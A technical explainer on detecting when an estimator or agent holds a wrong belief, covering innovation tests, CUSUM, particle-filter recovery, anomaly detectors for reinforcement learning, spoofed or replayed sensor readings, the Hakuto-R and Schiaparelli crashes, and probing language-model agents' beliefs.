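|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single NIS | 41² ÷ 400 = 4.2 | Below 6.63 | Pass |
| Sum of the ten NIS values | 16.1 | 2.16 to 25.19 | Pass |
| Mean innovation | 10 × 18² ÷ 400 = 8.1 | Below 6.63 | Alarm |

Neither the individual innovations nor their total is too large, but too many have the same sign. A worn wheel could explain this. If the robot travels 13.5 cm less than it predicts at each step, its innovations will average 18 cm.

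*Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* (2026) uses the same test of the mean to look for disturbances to undersea cables. It notes that the chi-square limit is valid only if the noise is Gaussian and independent over time. Otherwise, engineers should set the limit from a record of normal operation.

The normalized innovation squared (NIS) of a scalar measurement should average about 1. If it averages well above 1, the filter is overconfident or biased, and if it averages well below 1, the filter is too cautious and gives its own predictions the wrong weight.

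### Innovations of the right size but in the wrong order

Two errors in the assumed model can cancel out in the NIS. Suppose an engineer sets the robot's movement error to 7 cm instead of 15, and its sensor error to 20 cm instead of 10. The innovations are then almost exactly the size the filter predicts, and the NIS averages 1.00. But K is only 0.29, so the filter takes several steps to correct an error that it should mostly remove in one. Successive innovations therefore tend to have the same sign, with a correlation of about 0.53. With 100 independent innovations, the correlation would stay within about ±0.2 in 95% of cases, so a test of independence would easily find the fault.

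In a simulation, an engineer can also compare the belief with the true state. The normalised estimation error squared, or NEES, is

NEES = (x − x̂)² ÷ P

where x is the true state, x̂ is the filter's estimate, and P is the variance that the filter reports for that estimate. For n quantities, the NEES of a correct filter follows a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom. The badly tuned filter reports a standard deviation of 10.8 cm, but its errors have a standard deviation of 15.5 cm. Its NEES therefore averages about 2, even though its NIS looks perfect.

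*Weak in the NEES?* (2018) describes the usual test, in which the engineer simulates the system many times, averages the NEES across runs at each time step, and compares the average with an upper and a lower limit. For one quantity and 50 runs, the 95% limits are 0.65 and 1.43. The same procedure works for the NIS, which can also be averaged over time on real data if the innovations behave the same way throughout. A filter can pass the NEES test in simulation and still fail in use, because the simulator may share the filter's wrong model of the wheels.

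### Bad readings and bad beliefs

Many filters also use the NIS to discard faulty readings. *Schur-Neural KF* (2026) describes a partly learned filter for a simulated wheeled robot. On 1,500 test runs, its NIS for two measurements averaged 1.945, against an expected value of 2, and 95.4% of the values were within the 95% limit. In a second test with injected sensor faults, the filter skipped any update in which the NIS exceeded the 99% limit.

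Discarding readings makes the NIS harder to interpret. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that a filter accepts only the readings that are close to its predictions. If a correct filter discards everything beyond the 95% limit, the NIS of its remaining readings averages 0.76 instead of 1. If an overconfident filter uses an S that is a third too small, its NIS averages 1.5 over all readings but 0.90 over the accepted ones. An engineer who looked only at accepted readings would therefore conclude that S was slightly too large.

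A more serious problem is that a large innovation may come from a good reading and a bad belief. Suppose someone picks up the robot and puts it down 5 m further from the door. The next innovation is about 500 cm, with an NIS of about 625. If the filter accepts this reading, it removes three-quarters of the error, and two more readings bring the error below 10 cm. But a filter that discards readings above the 99% limit will reject this reading and those that follow. Each skipped update makes the filter less certain of the robot's position, which slowly widens the range of readings it accepts. It would typically take around a hundred steps to accept one again.

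Engineers can reduce this confusion by requiring an anomaly to persist. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) labels a robot "suspect" after several abnormal samples in a row and "fault" after a longer run. The label returns towards "healthy" only after enough normal samples. The method also stops declaring new faults while the filter is too uncertain for the test to be informative. If 1% of normal samples exceed the limit independently of each other, the chance that any three given consecutive samples all exceed it is about one in a million. But a small fault that only sometimes pushes the NIS over the limit may never produce three in a row.

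### Adding up evidence of a change

The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, detects small but lasting changes by adding up evidence from successive readings. Page introduced it in 1954. It compares two explanations of the data, one in which nothing has changed and one in which a specified change has occurred:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(f₁(xₙ) ÷ f₀(xₙ)))

Here, f₀(xₙ) is the probability of the latest reading without the change, and f₁(xₙ) is its probability after the change. W starts at zero, and the procedure raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold.

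After 50 readings of an open door, about 40 of them "open" and 10 "closed", the robot that assumes doors never move puts the odds that the door is open at about 10¹⁸ to 1. If someone then closes the door, the robot needs about 50 more readings to get back to even odds.

For CUSUM, f₀ describes readings at an open door and f₁ readings at a closed one. A "closed" reading adds ln 4, or 1.39, to W, and an "open" reading subtracts the same amount. While the door is open, W tends to fall but can't go below zero, so the first 50 readings can't build up a negative total that later evidence would have to offset. After the door closes, W rises by an average of 0.83 nats per reading. With a threshold of ln 1000, or 6.9, the alarm comes after about 8 readings.

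A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. W moves in steps of 1.39, so each threshold corresponds to a certain number more "closed" readings than "open" ones since W was last at zero.

| Excess of "closed" readings needed | Average delay, in readings | Average number of readings before a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 135 |
| 5 (threshold ln 1000) | 7.8 | 2,265 |
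| 7 | 11.1 | 36,395 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 2.3 million |

The delays assume the worst case, in which W is at zero when the door closes. Beyond the first few rows, each extra reading of excess adds about 1.7 readings to the delay and makes false alarms about four times rarer. The first row is equivalent to judging each reading alone, as in the older Shewhart chart from industrial quality control.

CUSUM's main theoretical advantage is that no other method can do much better when false alarms have to be rare. According to Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, the shortest achievable average delay is approximately

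ln(average time to a false alarm) ÷ KL(f₁ ‖ f₀)

The KL divergence here is the average evidence per reading, which is 0.83 nats for the door. The aged sensor, which is right only 60% of the time, gives 0.08 nats, so CUSUM with the same threshold takes about 80 readings. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no procedure has the shortest delay for every time of change. Lorden therefore compared procedures by their worst-case delay and proved that CUSUM is optimal in the limit of rare false alarms. Later work showed that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal at any false-alarm rate.

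These results assume independent readings and known distributions before and after the change. If the sensor fails and begins to return "open" and "closed" at random, the test for a closed door takes 30 readings on average to raise an alarm, and the alarm would wrongly indicate a closed door instead of a failed sensor. When engineers don't know what change to expect, they can use a general test of the innovations, but it will usually be slower than a CUSUM designed for the change that occurs.

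After an alarm, the robot still has to correct its belief. The last time W was at zero estimates when the door closed, so the robot can discard earlier readings and start again from even odds. Five more "closed" readings than "open" ones then give a probability of 0.999 that the door is closed. This probability is slightly too high, because the procedure chose the starting point that best fits a closed door.

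A robot that knows doors change 5% of the time would not need a separate detector, because two "closed" readings are enough to switch its belief from open to closed. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs* (2025) treats change detection as a POMDP in which the agent does not observe whether the change has happened and must decide when to raise an alarm. It uses the CUSUM statistic in place of the exact belief, which is useful when the agent lacks the model needed to compute that belief.

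CUSUM also needs a supply of new readings. The robot that always takes the detour never looks at the door, so W never changes. *DARLING* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method for changing environments, makes the agent probe for changes at regular intervals and restart its learning after an alarm. Its analysis bounds the probabilities of false alarms and late detections. But detection can be slow when probes are rare. If the robot looks at the door only once every ten days, a test that needs 8 readings will take about 80 days.

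### When a particle filter loses the true state

At each step, a particle filter moves each of its sampled states, or particles, according to the agent's action and weights it by the probability of the new reading in that state. It then resamples, drawing a new set of particles in proportion to these weights. Resampling concentrates the particles on likely states, but it can also eliminate the true state by chance.

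*Beliefs* gives the example of a caver resting in a dark maze who keeps running a particle filter. The caver learns nothing new, so the belief should stay the same. But each round of resampling randomly drops some positions, and later rounds can't bring them back. Eventually all the particles are in one place, which may be the wrong one. Suppose a robot has 100 particles divided equally between two rooms that look identical to its sensors. With independent draws, one room loses all its particles after about 140 rounds on average, and half the time it is the room the robot is in.

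A common safeguard is to calculate the effective sample size:

1 ÷ Σᵢ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of particle i and the weights sum to 1. For 100 particles, this is 100 if all weights are equal and 1 if a single particle has all the weight. Many filters resample only when it falls below a set level, so they don't lose particles when the readings are uninformative. But the effective sample size can't show that a filter has already lost the true state, because 100 particles in the same wrong place also have equal weights.

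A particle filter can also fail suddenly. In the kidnapped-robot problem, someone moves a robot without its knowledge, so its particles are all near its old position. *Beliefs* describes a remedy that monitors the average weight of the particles before the filter rescales them to sum to 1. This average measures how well the belief predicted the latest reading. The filter keeps two running averages of it, a fast one that follows recent readings and a slow one that serves as a baseline. When the fast average falls well below the slow one, the filter replaces a share of its particles with random ones from across the map:

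share replaced = max(0, 1 − ν × fast average ÷ slow average)

The usual value of ν is 2, so replacement starts once the fast average falls below half the slow one. A fixed limit on the average weight would work less well, because noisy sensors lower the weights even when the belief is right.

In the textbook's example, the caver has 16 identical particles in the wrong place and moves to a position where the walls don't match. Both averages start at 1. Over the next three readings, the fast average falls to 0.70, 0.49 and then 0.34, while the slow average falls only to 0.97. The filter replaces no particles after the first two readings and about 5 of the 16 after the third. If the caver had stayed where the walls happened to match, both averages would have remained at 1 and the filter would never have added a particle.

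*Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments* (Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar, 2026) tests this kind of recovery on a small drone with four range sensors. In a simulated kidnapping, the full method recovered in 2.9 seconds, while a standard particle filter took 16.9 seconds. The full method also ignores readings that don't fit the map at the drone's estimated position, because these may come from people or other moving obstacles.

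Without this filtering, random particles made the drone's position estimates worse. The table gives the mean position error in simulations with moving obstacles but no kidnapping.

| Room and flight path | Standard filter | Random particles only | Reading filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 m, S-shaped | 7.5 cm | 22.0 cm | 4.8 cm | 4.7 cm |
| 6 × 6 m, square | 6.3 cm | 35.6 cm | 4.3 cm | 4.8 cm |
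| 10 × 10 m, S-shaped | 11.6 cm | 12.7 cm | 4.6 cm | 4.5 cm |
| 10 × 10 m, square | 12.3 cm | 73.3 cm | 5.3 cm | 5.2 cm |

Moving obstacles made the readings less likely, and the filter incorrectly treated this as evidence of a wrong estimate. The settings probably made this worse. The fast average gave the newest reading 90% of the weight, compared with the 10% recommended in the textbook. Replacement also began whenever the fast average fell below the slow one by any amount, so a single blocked sensor could trigger a false alarm.

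Filtering out readings that don't fit the map can also discard evidence that the drone is lost. If the drone's estimate is so wrong that the filter rejects the readings from all four sensors, the method adds no random particles. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar acknowledge that this can delay recovery, but report that it rarely happened in their experiments. They suggest temporarily accepting all readings after the filter has rejected every reading for several steps.

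An agent that has lost track of its position may fail to recover it even when it starts searching immediately. In *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling* (2026), researchers moved a robot to ten places in a laboratory and ten in a flat, and each time immediately made a widely used particle filter search the whole map. The filter found a single position in seven of the laboratory cases, taking 59 seconds on average, and in two of the cases in the flat. The researchers' own method succeeded in all twenty. It calculates the robot's position from scratch at every step, so it doesn't have to detect that the robot has been moved.

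### Detecting localisation failures from the estimates alone

Some estimators don't report innovations or a usable variance. In *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot*, Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of failure in the output of three such estimators on a drone. The estimators combined motion sensors with a camera, lidar or radar. They argue that the variances these estimators report are often too small. Engineers usually tune the assumed sensor noise to get good performance, so it doesn't reflect the sensor's actual errors. An estimator can also wrongly treat a disturbance as a change in the motion sensor's bias, which leaves the innovations small and the position estimate wrong.

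One method uses only the estimated velocity over the last second. A drone's real velocity usually changes slowly, but when the sensors disagree, the estimate tends to jump back and forth. The method therefore measures what share of the estimated signal is rapid fluctuation and raises an alarm if that share exceeds a threshold.

The researchers tested it on 23 minutes of outdoor flight, split into 0.1-second windows. They had no record of the true velocity, so when two systems agreed and the third did not, they labelled the third as faulty. When more than one system had clearly failed, they labelled the data by hand.

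| System | Faulty windows detected | Alarms that were correct | Faulty windows detected, threshold from healthy data | Alarms that were correct, threshold from healthy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 58% | 84% | 57% | 86% |
| Camera | 60% | 72% | 45% | 84% |
| Radar | 51% | 61% | 53% | 58% |

The first two columns of results use settings chosen for each system using labelled failures. For the last two, the researchers used only healthy data, which is much easier to collect in practice, and set the threshold so that 1.5% of healthy windows would exceed it. At ten windows per second, that means an average of nine false alarms per minute, although some would occur together. An operator would probably want to see several abnormal windows in a row before stopping the drone.

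The camera system tended to drift gradually, and the method often missed this drift. *Noctif3R* (2026), which describes a mapping system for near-dark scenes, reports that another monitor, designed to predict silent failures, did worse, with an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance.

### Detecting changed dynamics in reinforcement learning

An agent trained by reinforcement learning often has no explicit model for computing innovations. Engineers can train a separate model on records of normal operation to predict the next state from the current state and action, then use its prediction error as the innovation. A large error may mean that the environment no longer behaves as it did during training.

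In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal episodes of up to 500 steps, then ran 20 episodes for each of nine kinds of fault, introducing the fault at step 166. AUROC here is the chance that a step after the fault gets a higher anomaly score than a step at the same point in a normal episode. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each of six faults.

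| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged when 95% of faulty steps are | Average delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Statistics of recent readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Engine command gets stuck | Rarity of the current state | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| All movements become larger | Prediction error | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements become larger gradually | Prediction error | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
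| Sensor readings arrive late | Prediction error | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movements become larger only when the main engine fires | Prediction error | 0.636 | 88% | 334 (no alarms) |

Sensor noise was easy to detect, but changes in the dynamics were harder. Prediction error was the best detector for most of these changes, but it was slow to raise an alarm because its threshold was the highest error seen on normal validation data, which few faulty steps exceeded. When all movements became larger, a detector based on simple statistics of recent readings had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899, but it raised the alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for prediction error. The AUROC of prediction error rose from 0.608 when the fault made movements 15% larger to 0.927 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size.

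CUSUM did poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.495. The theory behind it assumes independent readings and a known change, so this result doesn't contradict the theory. A lander's speed and height change throughout a normal descent, so a sum of deviations from a fixed average can grow even when nothing is wrong. For the fault that affected only the main engine, CUSUM had the shortest delay of any detector, 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, so its early alarms were probably false ones that happened to fall after the fault began. Delays are meaningful only when reported with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

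Simpler detectors did better in a different set of tests. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested *DEEDEE*, a detector that uses only two statistics for each measured quantity: its average over the last ten steps, and how similar its latest value is to the earlier ones. They added noise that persisted from one step to the next, either to the agent's observations or to the environment's dynamics. On a simulated robot arm with disturbed dynamics, DEEDEE's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, while a prediction-error detector scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

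Prediction error did much better than DEEDEE on the same arm when the researchers severely changed its actions or applied an outside force, scoring 0.95 to 0.99 on these four tests compared with DEEDEE's 0.65 to 0.72. The paper states that DEEDEE beat prediction error in all 12 tests with noisy observations, but its results show one exception, in which prediction error scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82.

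Some of the results in *DEEDEE* may also be too high. Aljaafari and colleagues compared steps before and after the start of each anomaly, so a detector could get credit for anomaly scores that rise towards the end of every episode. Mittag and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in one of their detectors, which had an AUROC of 0.901 when they compared early steps with late ones, but only 0.539 when they compared faulty and normal episodes at the same step.

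## Divergences that observation tests miss

An innovation test can detect an error only if the error makes the agent's observations differ from its predictions. It misses a wrong belief that predicts exactly the observations the true state produces. It can also miss an error when someone falsifies the observations, or when the agent's own software discards those that contradict its belief.

### Hidden states that produce the same readings

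Suppose the delivery robot's door sensor gets stuck and returns "open" every time, but the robot still assumes the sensor is right 80% of the time. After ten looks, the robot puts the odds at about a million to one in favor of the door being open, even if the door is closed.

A test of the readings can eventually show that the sensor is faulty, because a working sensor at an open door would give 20 "open" readings in a row only about 1% of the time. But it can't show whether the door is open, since the stuck sensor returns "open" in either state. The test could also miss a sensor that returned "open" at random 80% of the time, because its readings would look just like those of a working sensor at an open door.

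A better model would at least keep the robot from becoming overconfident. Suppose it starts at even odds and allows a 1% chance that the sensor is stuck on "open".

| "Open" readings in a row | Belief in "open" if the robot assumes a working sensor | Belief in "open" if it allows for a stuck sensor | Probability that the sensor is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
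| 10 | 0.999999 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 20 | Nearly 1 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 50 | Nearly 1 | 0.50 | 0.999 |

With the better model, the robot's belief that the door is open rises at first and then falls, because a long unbroken run of "open" readings is better evidence of a stuck sensor than of an open door. After 50 readings the robot is back at even odds, and more readings will not change that, because a stuck sensor gives no information about the door.

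To find out more, the robot has to do something other than look. It could push gently against the door. If its wheels stall 95% of the time when the door is closed and 5% of the time when it is open, a stall lowers the belief in "open" from 0.5 to 0.05, and free movement raises it to 0.95. This works because the wheels don't depend on the door sensor. If the robot pushed and then relied on another look, the stuck sensor would return "open" whether the door was open or closed.

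Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define this kind of equivalence for linear systems, which they use to model power grids and water networks. An attack or fault u is undetectable if some normal run would have produced the same output:

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t

Here y is the output, and x₁ and x₂ are two possible starting states. A monitor that checks each moment's readings separately can't detect interference that acts only on the system's dynamics. A monitor that also checks how readings follow from earlier ones can detect much more, but not everything. In one of their examples, an attacker steals water from a reservoir in a simulated network, and the output could have come from a normal run.

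### Falsified observations

Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP*, calculate how far one false reading can move a belief. Their "deceptive kernel" is a function that replaces the agent's observation with another one. Suppose there are two states, the agent gives the true one a probability b, and its sensor is right with probability p. The new probability of the true state is

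- after a true reading: b′ = pb ÷ (pb + (1 − p)(1 − b))
- after a false reading: b″ = (1 − p)b ÷ ((1 − p)b + p(1 − b))

The ratio b′ ÷ b″ lies between 1 and (p ÷ (1 − p))², where p is the probability that the sensor is right. If p is 85%, the upper limit is 32.11.

| Prior probability of the true state | After a true reading | After a false reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.054 | 0.0018 | 30 |
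| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 1.6 |

The ratio approaches 32 only if the agent had already almost ruled out the true state, and then neither reading changes its belief much in absolute terms. Whatever the prior, a true reading multiplies the odds of the true state by 5.67 and a false one divides them by 5.67, so the resulting odds differ by a factor of 32.11.

Zhang and Zhu tested three kinds of falsification on a puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent can listen for the tiger before choosing a door, and what it hears is normally right 85% of the time. The table gives the results for 1,000 episodes of each kind.

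| Readings that were correct | Chose the safe door | Chose the tiger's door | Never chose | Average number of listens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (no interference) | 895 | 105 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 60% | 623 | 376 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 50% (random) | 488 | 479 | 33 | 5.20 |
| 0% (always false) | 0 | 999 | 1 | 1.28 |

Random readings often contradicted each other, so the agent kept listening, and a monitor could have detected the conflict. Readings that were always false never contradicted each other, and the agent chose a door after an average of 1.28 readings, which is far too few for a statistical test.

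Constant lying can still change the statistics over many episodes. Suppose the door is open on two days out of three and the robot has a perfect sensor. If an attacker reverses every reading, the robot will see "open" on only one day in three, and a test will soon detect the change. A more careful attacker reports "open" whenever the door is closed, and "closed" on half of the days when it is open. The robot then sees "open" on two days out of three, as usual, but the reading is correct on only one day in three.

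*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with the same probabilities, in which the victim's average reward falls from 1 to 1/6. Reversing every reading would reduce the reward to 0, so the attacker does less damage than it could in order to avoid detection. The victim's observations have the same distribution with and without the attack, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is zero and no test of the observations can do better than guessing.

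For tasks with many steps, an attacker can show the victim a false starting position and then simulate how the environment would respond from there to the victim's actual actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attacks that stay close to the normal statistics without matching them exactly. They ran these on four simulated control tasks against a CUSUM detector with a false-positive rate of 3%. The detector caught older attacks almost every time but rarely caught the new ones. Ten volunteers who watched videos of two of the tasks rated the new attacks unsuspicious about as often as they did normal runs.

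The researchers tuned the attacks to the detector's sensitivity, so these results apply to an attacker who knows the detector well. They also assumed that the victim has no separate measurement of its reward. A robot that senses its collisions would have one, and would soon learn that its door readings were wrong.

A cruder method is to record a system's readings and play them back later. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) finds that a chi-square test of the innovations can fail to detect such a replay. If the gap between the filter's current estimate and the recorded run shrinks toward zero, the innovations soon look as normal as they did originally. If the gap grows, the test will eventually detect the attack.

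Language-model agents can also receive falsified observations, because they read web pages and tool output, which *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) treats as unvalidated observations.

### Rejecting true readings

A filter that discards surprising readings as sensor faults will also discard true ones once its belief is wrong, as with the robot that someone moved 5 m. Two spacecraft have crashed after their software treated a disagreement with a working altimeter as an altimeter fault. The Japanese company ispace (2023) analysed the crash of the lunar lander Hakuto-R Mission 1, and ESA's inspector general reported on the Mars lander Schiaparelli in *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017).

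| | Hakuto-R Mission 1 (April 2023) | Schiaparelli (October 2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | At the surface, with an altitude of zero | Nearly upside down and below the surface |
| True state | About 5 km up | Upright under its parachute, about 3.7 km up |
| Action | Kept descending slowly until the fuel ran out, then fell | Released the parachute, fired the thrusters for 3 seconds, then fell |
| Check that would have caught the error | Compare the jump in altitude with a map of the terrain | Refuse any negative altitude |

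Hakuto-R estimated its altitude from motion sensors and compared the result with a laser rangefinder. According to SpaceNews, the two agreed until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground dropped away and the measured altitude rose by 3 km. The software classified the rangefinder as faulty and ignored it from then on. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said this rule was a deliberate choice "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". The lander went on descending at about 1 m/s and finally hit the ground at more than 100 m/s.

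The company originally planned to land on a plain with few craters. It changed the site after completing the critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the new route. Simulating the descent over that terrain could have exposed the fault before launch. During the flight, the software could have used a terrain map to predict the jump. It could also have detected that the lander kept descending without touching anything after its estimated altitude reached zero.

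Schiaparelli's software also assumed that any conflict between the radar altimeter and its own estimates was the radar's fault, because its designers had considered no other cause, but it did not discard the altimeter's readings. The craft's rapid swinging under the parachute had overloaded the rotation sensor. The software treated the swinging as steady rotation at the sensor's maximum rate, which made its orientation estimate wrong by about 165 degrees. When the altimeter switched on, its measurements conflicted with the software's estimates for more than 5 seconds. The software then accepted the radar's distances anyway, because the craft couldn't land without the radar, and combined them with the wrong orientation.

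The software calculated altitude as the measured distance times the cosine of the craft's estimated angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a correct distance of 3.7 km becomes an altitude of about −3.6 km. The rule for switching off the thrusters depended on the craft's total energy, and the large negative altitude made the calculated energy so low that the software switched them off as soon as it could.

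Tolker-Nielsen recommends several simple checks. Altitude cannot be negative, and it cannot drop from 3.7 km to below zero in one second. The radar was also receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the craft had been upside down. The inquiry board believed the craft might still have been able to land after the orientation error, because the radar could have helped recalculate its orientation.

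Extensive simulation did not reveal the problem because the parachute model left out oscillations that the board considered enough to explain the rapid swinging. The engineers also expected the rotation sensor to signal an overload for only 15 milliseconds. The inquiry found that the landing would probably have succeeded if the signal had been that short.

Always trusting the altimeter would not be safe either. ispace's next lander crashed in June 2025 because, according to ispace (2025), its rangefinder began giving valid altitude readings too late for the craft to slow down. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that the company said its software fixes from the first mission had worked.

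A delay alone can also make a filter reject an accurate measurement. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* notes that when a vehicle is moving quickly, an accurate but late measurement may no longer match the filter's prediction. If the filter accepts late measurements without correcting for the delay, errors can build up.

### Independent sensors

A second sensor helps only if it does not share the first one's faults. Schiaparelli's radar measured distance independently, but the software needed the orientation estimate to convert that distance into an altitude, so the altitude was not an independent check on the orientation.

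When two sensors disagree, the disagreement also doesn't show which one is wrong. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, in linear systems, a monitor can identify every attack on k channels if and only if it can detect every attack on up to 2k channels. If only two sensors measure a quantity, an attacker can shift both readings equally without being detected, so the monitor can't always identify a single faulty sensor. If three sensors measure the quantity, the monitor can always identify a single faulty one.

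ispace expected better landing sensors and more tests to add as much as 1.5 billion yen (about $10 million) to the cost of its next two missions. Schiaparelli's designers had planned duplicate electronics but dropped them for lack of funds. Tolker-Nielsen reports that this change, together with pressure to meet the launch date, led to shortcuts in the fault-detection software.

### Actions that test a belief

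An agent can calculate whether a test is worth running. At even odds, the delivery robot's best choice without a test is the detour, which earns 3. If it pushes the door first, half the time its wheels will move freely, and driving through will then earn 8 on average. Otherwise it will take the detour. The overall average is 5.5, which is 2.5 more than without the test, so the push is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 2.5.

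This calculation fails when the agent is overconfident. The robot that puts the odds at a million to one that the door is open assigns no value to pushing, because even after a stall the odds would be about 55,000 to one and it would still drive. It would take five stalls in a row to make the detour look better. Engineers therefore have to schedule tests in advance rather than let such an agent decide when to test its belief.

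Tests can also reveal replayed readings. In dynamic watermarking, the controller adds small random movements that it knows but the attacker does not. Genuine readings reflect these movements, unlike replayed ones. However, the movements make control less accurate. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes the usual design problem as choosing the strength of the movements to maximise the chance of detection while keeping the loss of performance within a limit.

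Suppose the robot with the range sensor has to stay at a fixed distance from the door. At each step it uses its estimated position to move back toward that distance, and adds a random movement. An attacker replays readings from an earlier day, when the robot was doing the same.

| Typical random movement | Typical distance from the correct position in normal use | Average NIS during a replay | Readings needed to detect the replay |
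|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 cm | 1.0 | Undetectable |
| 10 cm | 20 cm | 1.5 | About 150 |
| 20 cm | 26 cm | 3.0 | About 20 |

The last column assumes a false-alarm rate of 1% and a 90% chance of detection, using the sum of the NIS values.

Watermarking does not catch the most capable attackers. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an undetectable attack on a linear system stays undetectable when a test signal is added. They assume the worst case, an attacker who knows the whole system and its state at all times. In a linear system, the signal changes the output by the same amount with or without an attack, so two runs that looked identical before still do. Pushing the door works because the result depends on the hidden state, since the robot is stopped only if the door is closed.

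### Limits on confidence

Limiting the robot's confidence makes tests more useful. If its belief in "open" can't exceed 0.98, one stall lowers the belief to 0.72, and the detour becomes the better choice. But the limit also prevents the robot from ever being sure enough for very high-stakes decisions. If driving were worthwhile only above 0.9999, the robot would stay put no matter how much evidence it had.

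In a Kalman filter, the equivalent is to keep the reported variance from becoming too small, which also widens the range of readings the filter accepts. With the 99% limit, the driving robot normally rejects readings more than 51 cm from its prediction. To accept a reading 5 m away, it would always have to treat its predicted position as uncertain by nearly 2 m. It would then rely almost entirely on the latest reading, so a faulty reading 5 m off would move its estimate by nearly 5 m.

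A milder method is underweighting, which makes the filter respond less strongly to a reading when its own estimate is very uncertain. In nonlinear problems, a filter's reported variance can shrink faster than its actual error, and useful readings then have too little effect on the estimate. Suppose the robot's position is uncertain by 1 m and it takes a reading with an error of 10 cm. An ordinary update reduces the reported uncertainty to about 10 cm. If the filter inflates the contribution of its own uncertainty to S by 20%, the update reduces it to only about 19 cm. Underweighting slows convergence when the ordinary update would have been right.

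*Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), recommends underweighting. It also recommends a way to reset the filter's uncertainty without changing its estimate, and a backup trajectory that new measurements do not alter, from which the filter can restart. If a filter rejects readings automatically, operators should be able to override it. An operator might have had time to do so on Hakuto-R, since radio signals reach the Moon in just over a second. Schiaparelli's descent took about six minutes, and signals between Earth and Mars take several minutes each way, so only the onboard software could have corrected the error in time.

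## Finding out what an agent believes when it keeps no explicit record

When an agent keeps no explicit record of its beliefs, investigators have to infer them from its answers, activations or actions. These methods require different kinds of access to the agent, and with any of them investigators can mistake something else for a belief.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What can pass for the belief |
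|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | A way to put questions to the agent | The effect of the wording, or an answer that plays no part in the agent's choices |
| Reading activations | The network's activations, and training examples with a known state or belief | Information that the network holds but does not use |
| Inferring from behaviour | The agent's goals, and its choices in many situations | An unusual preference |

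### Asking the agent

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) questioned language-model agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. The agents sometimes ignored what they had just observed. One agent saw a knife on a table and then reasoned that it still had to find a knife. The researchers collected 100 such cases from agents trained to imitate expert runs and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

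To find out what an agent believed, they added a yes-or-no question to its record of past actions and observations, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They then read the logits, the scores from which a language model calculates the probability of each possible next token. The logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" is the log odds that the model will answer "yes". Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the record contains, so the researchers also asked each question with an empty record and subtracted the result:

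β = [ℓ(yes) − ℓ(no)] with the record − [ℓ(yes) − ℓ(no)] with an empty record

Finally, they multiplied β by +1 if the correct answer was "yes" and by −1 if it was "no". A positive score means the agent leans towards the correct answer, and a larger score suggests more confidence.

Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot, and the question is whether the door is open. With an empty record the log odds of "yes" are 2.0, and with the robot's readings they are 1.5, so β is −0.5. If the door is open, the score is also −0.5, which counts as a wrong belief. But the model would still answer "yes" with a probability of about 0.82. Subtracting the log odds for the empty record corrects for the effect of the wording, but it also removes the model's prior. Under Bayes' rule, the change in log odds measures only the strength of the evidence, so the score is better read as how far the record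 has moved the agent towards the truth or away from it.

Wang and colleagues took this reading at three points in each case:

- before the agent's last action;
- after the action, but before the agent saw the result;
- after the agent saw the result.

Before the action, the scores were close to zero. After it, they were strongly negative, and the new observation raised them only slightly. In terms of Bayes' rule, the prediction step introduced the error, and the correction step was too weak to remove it. The fault is keeping the prediction after the observation has contradicted it, which Wang and colleagues call belief inertia. A wrong prediction alone is not a fault, since an observation can surprise even an ideal agent.

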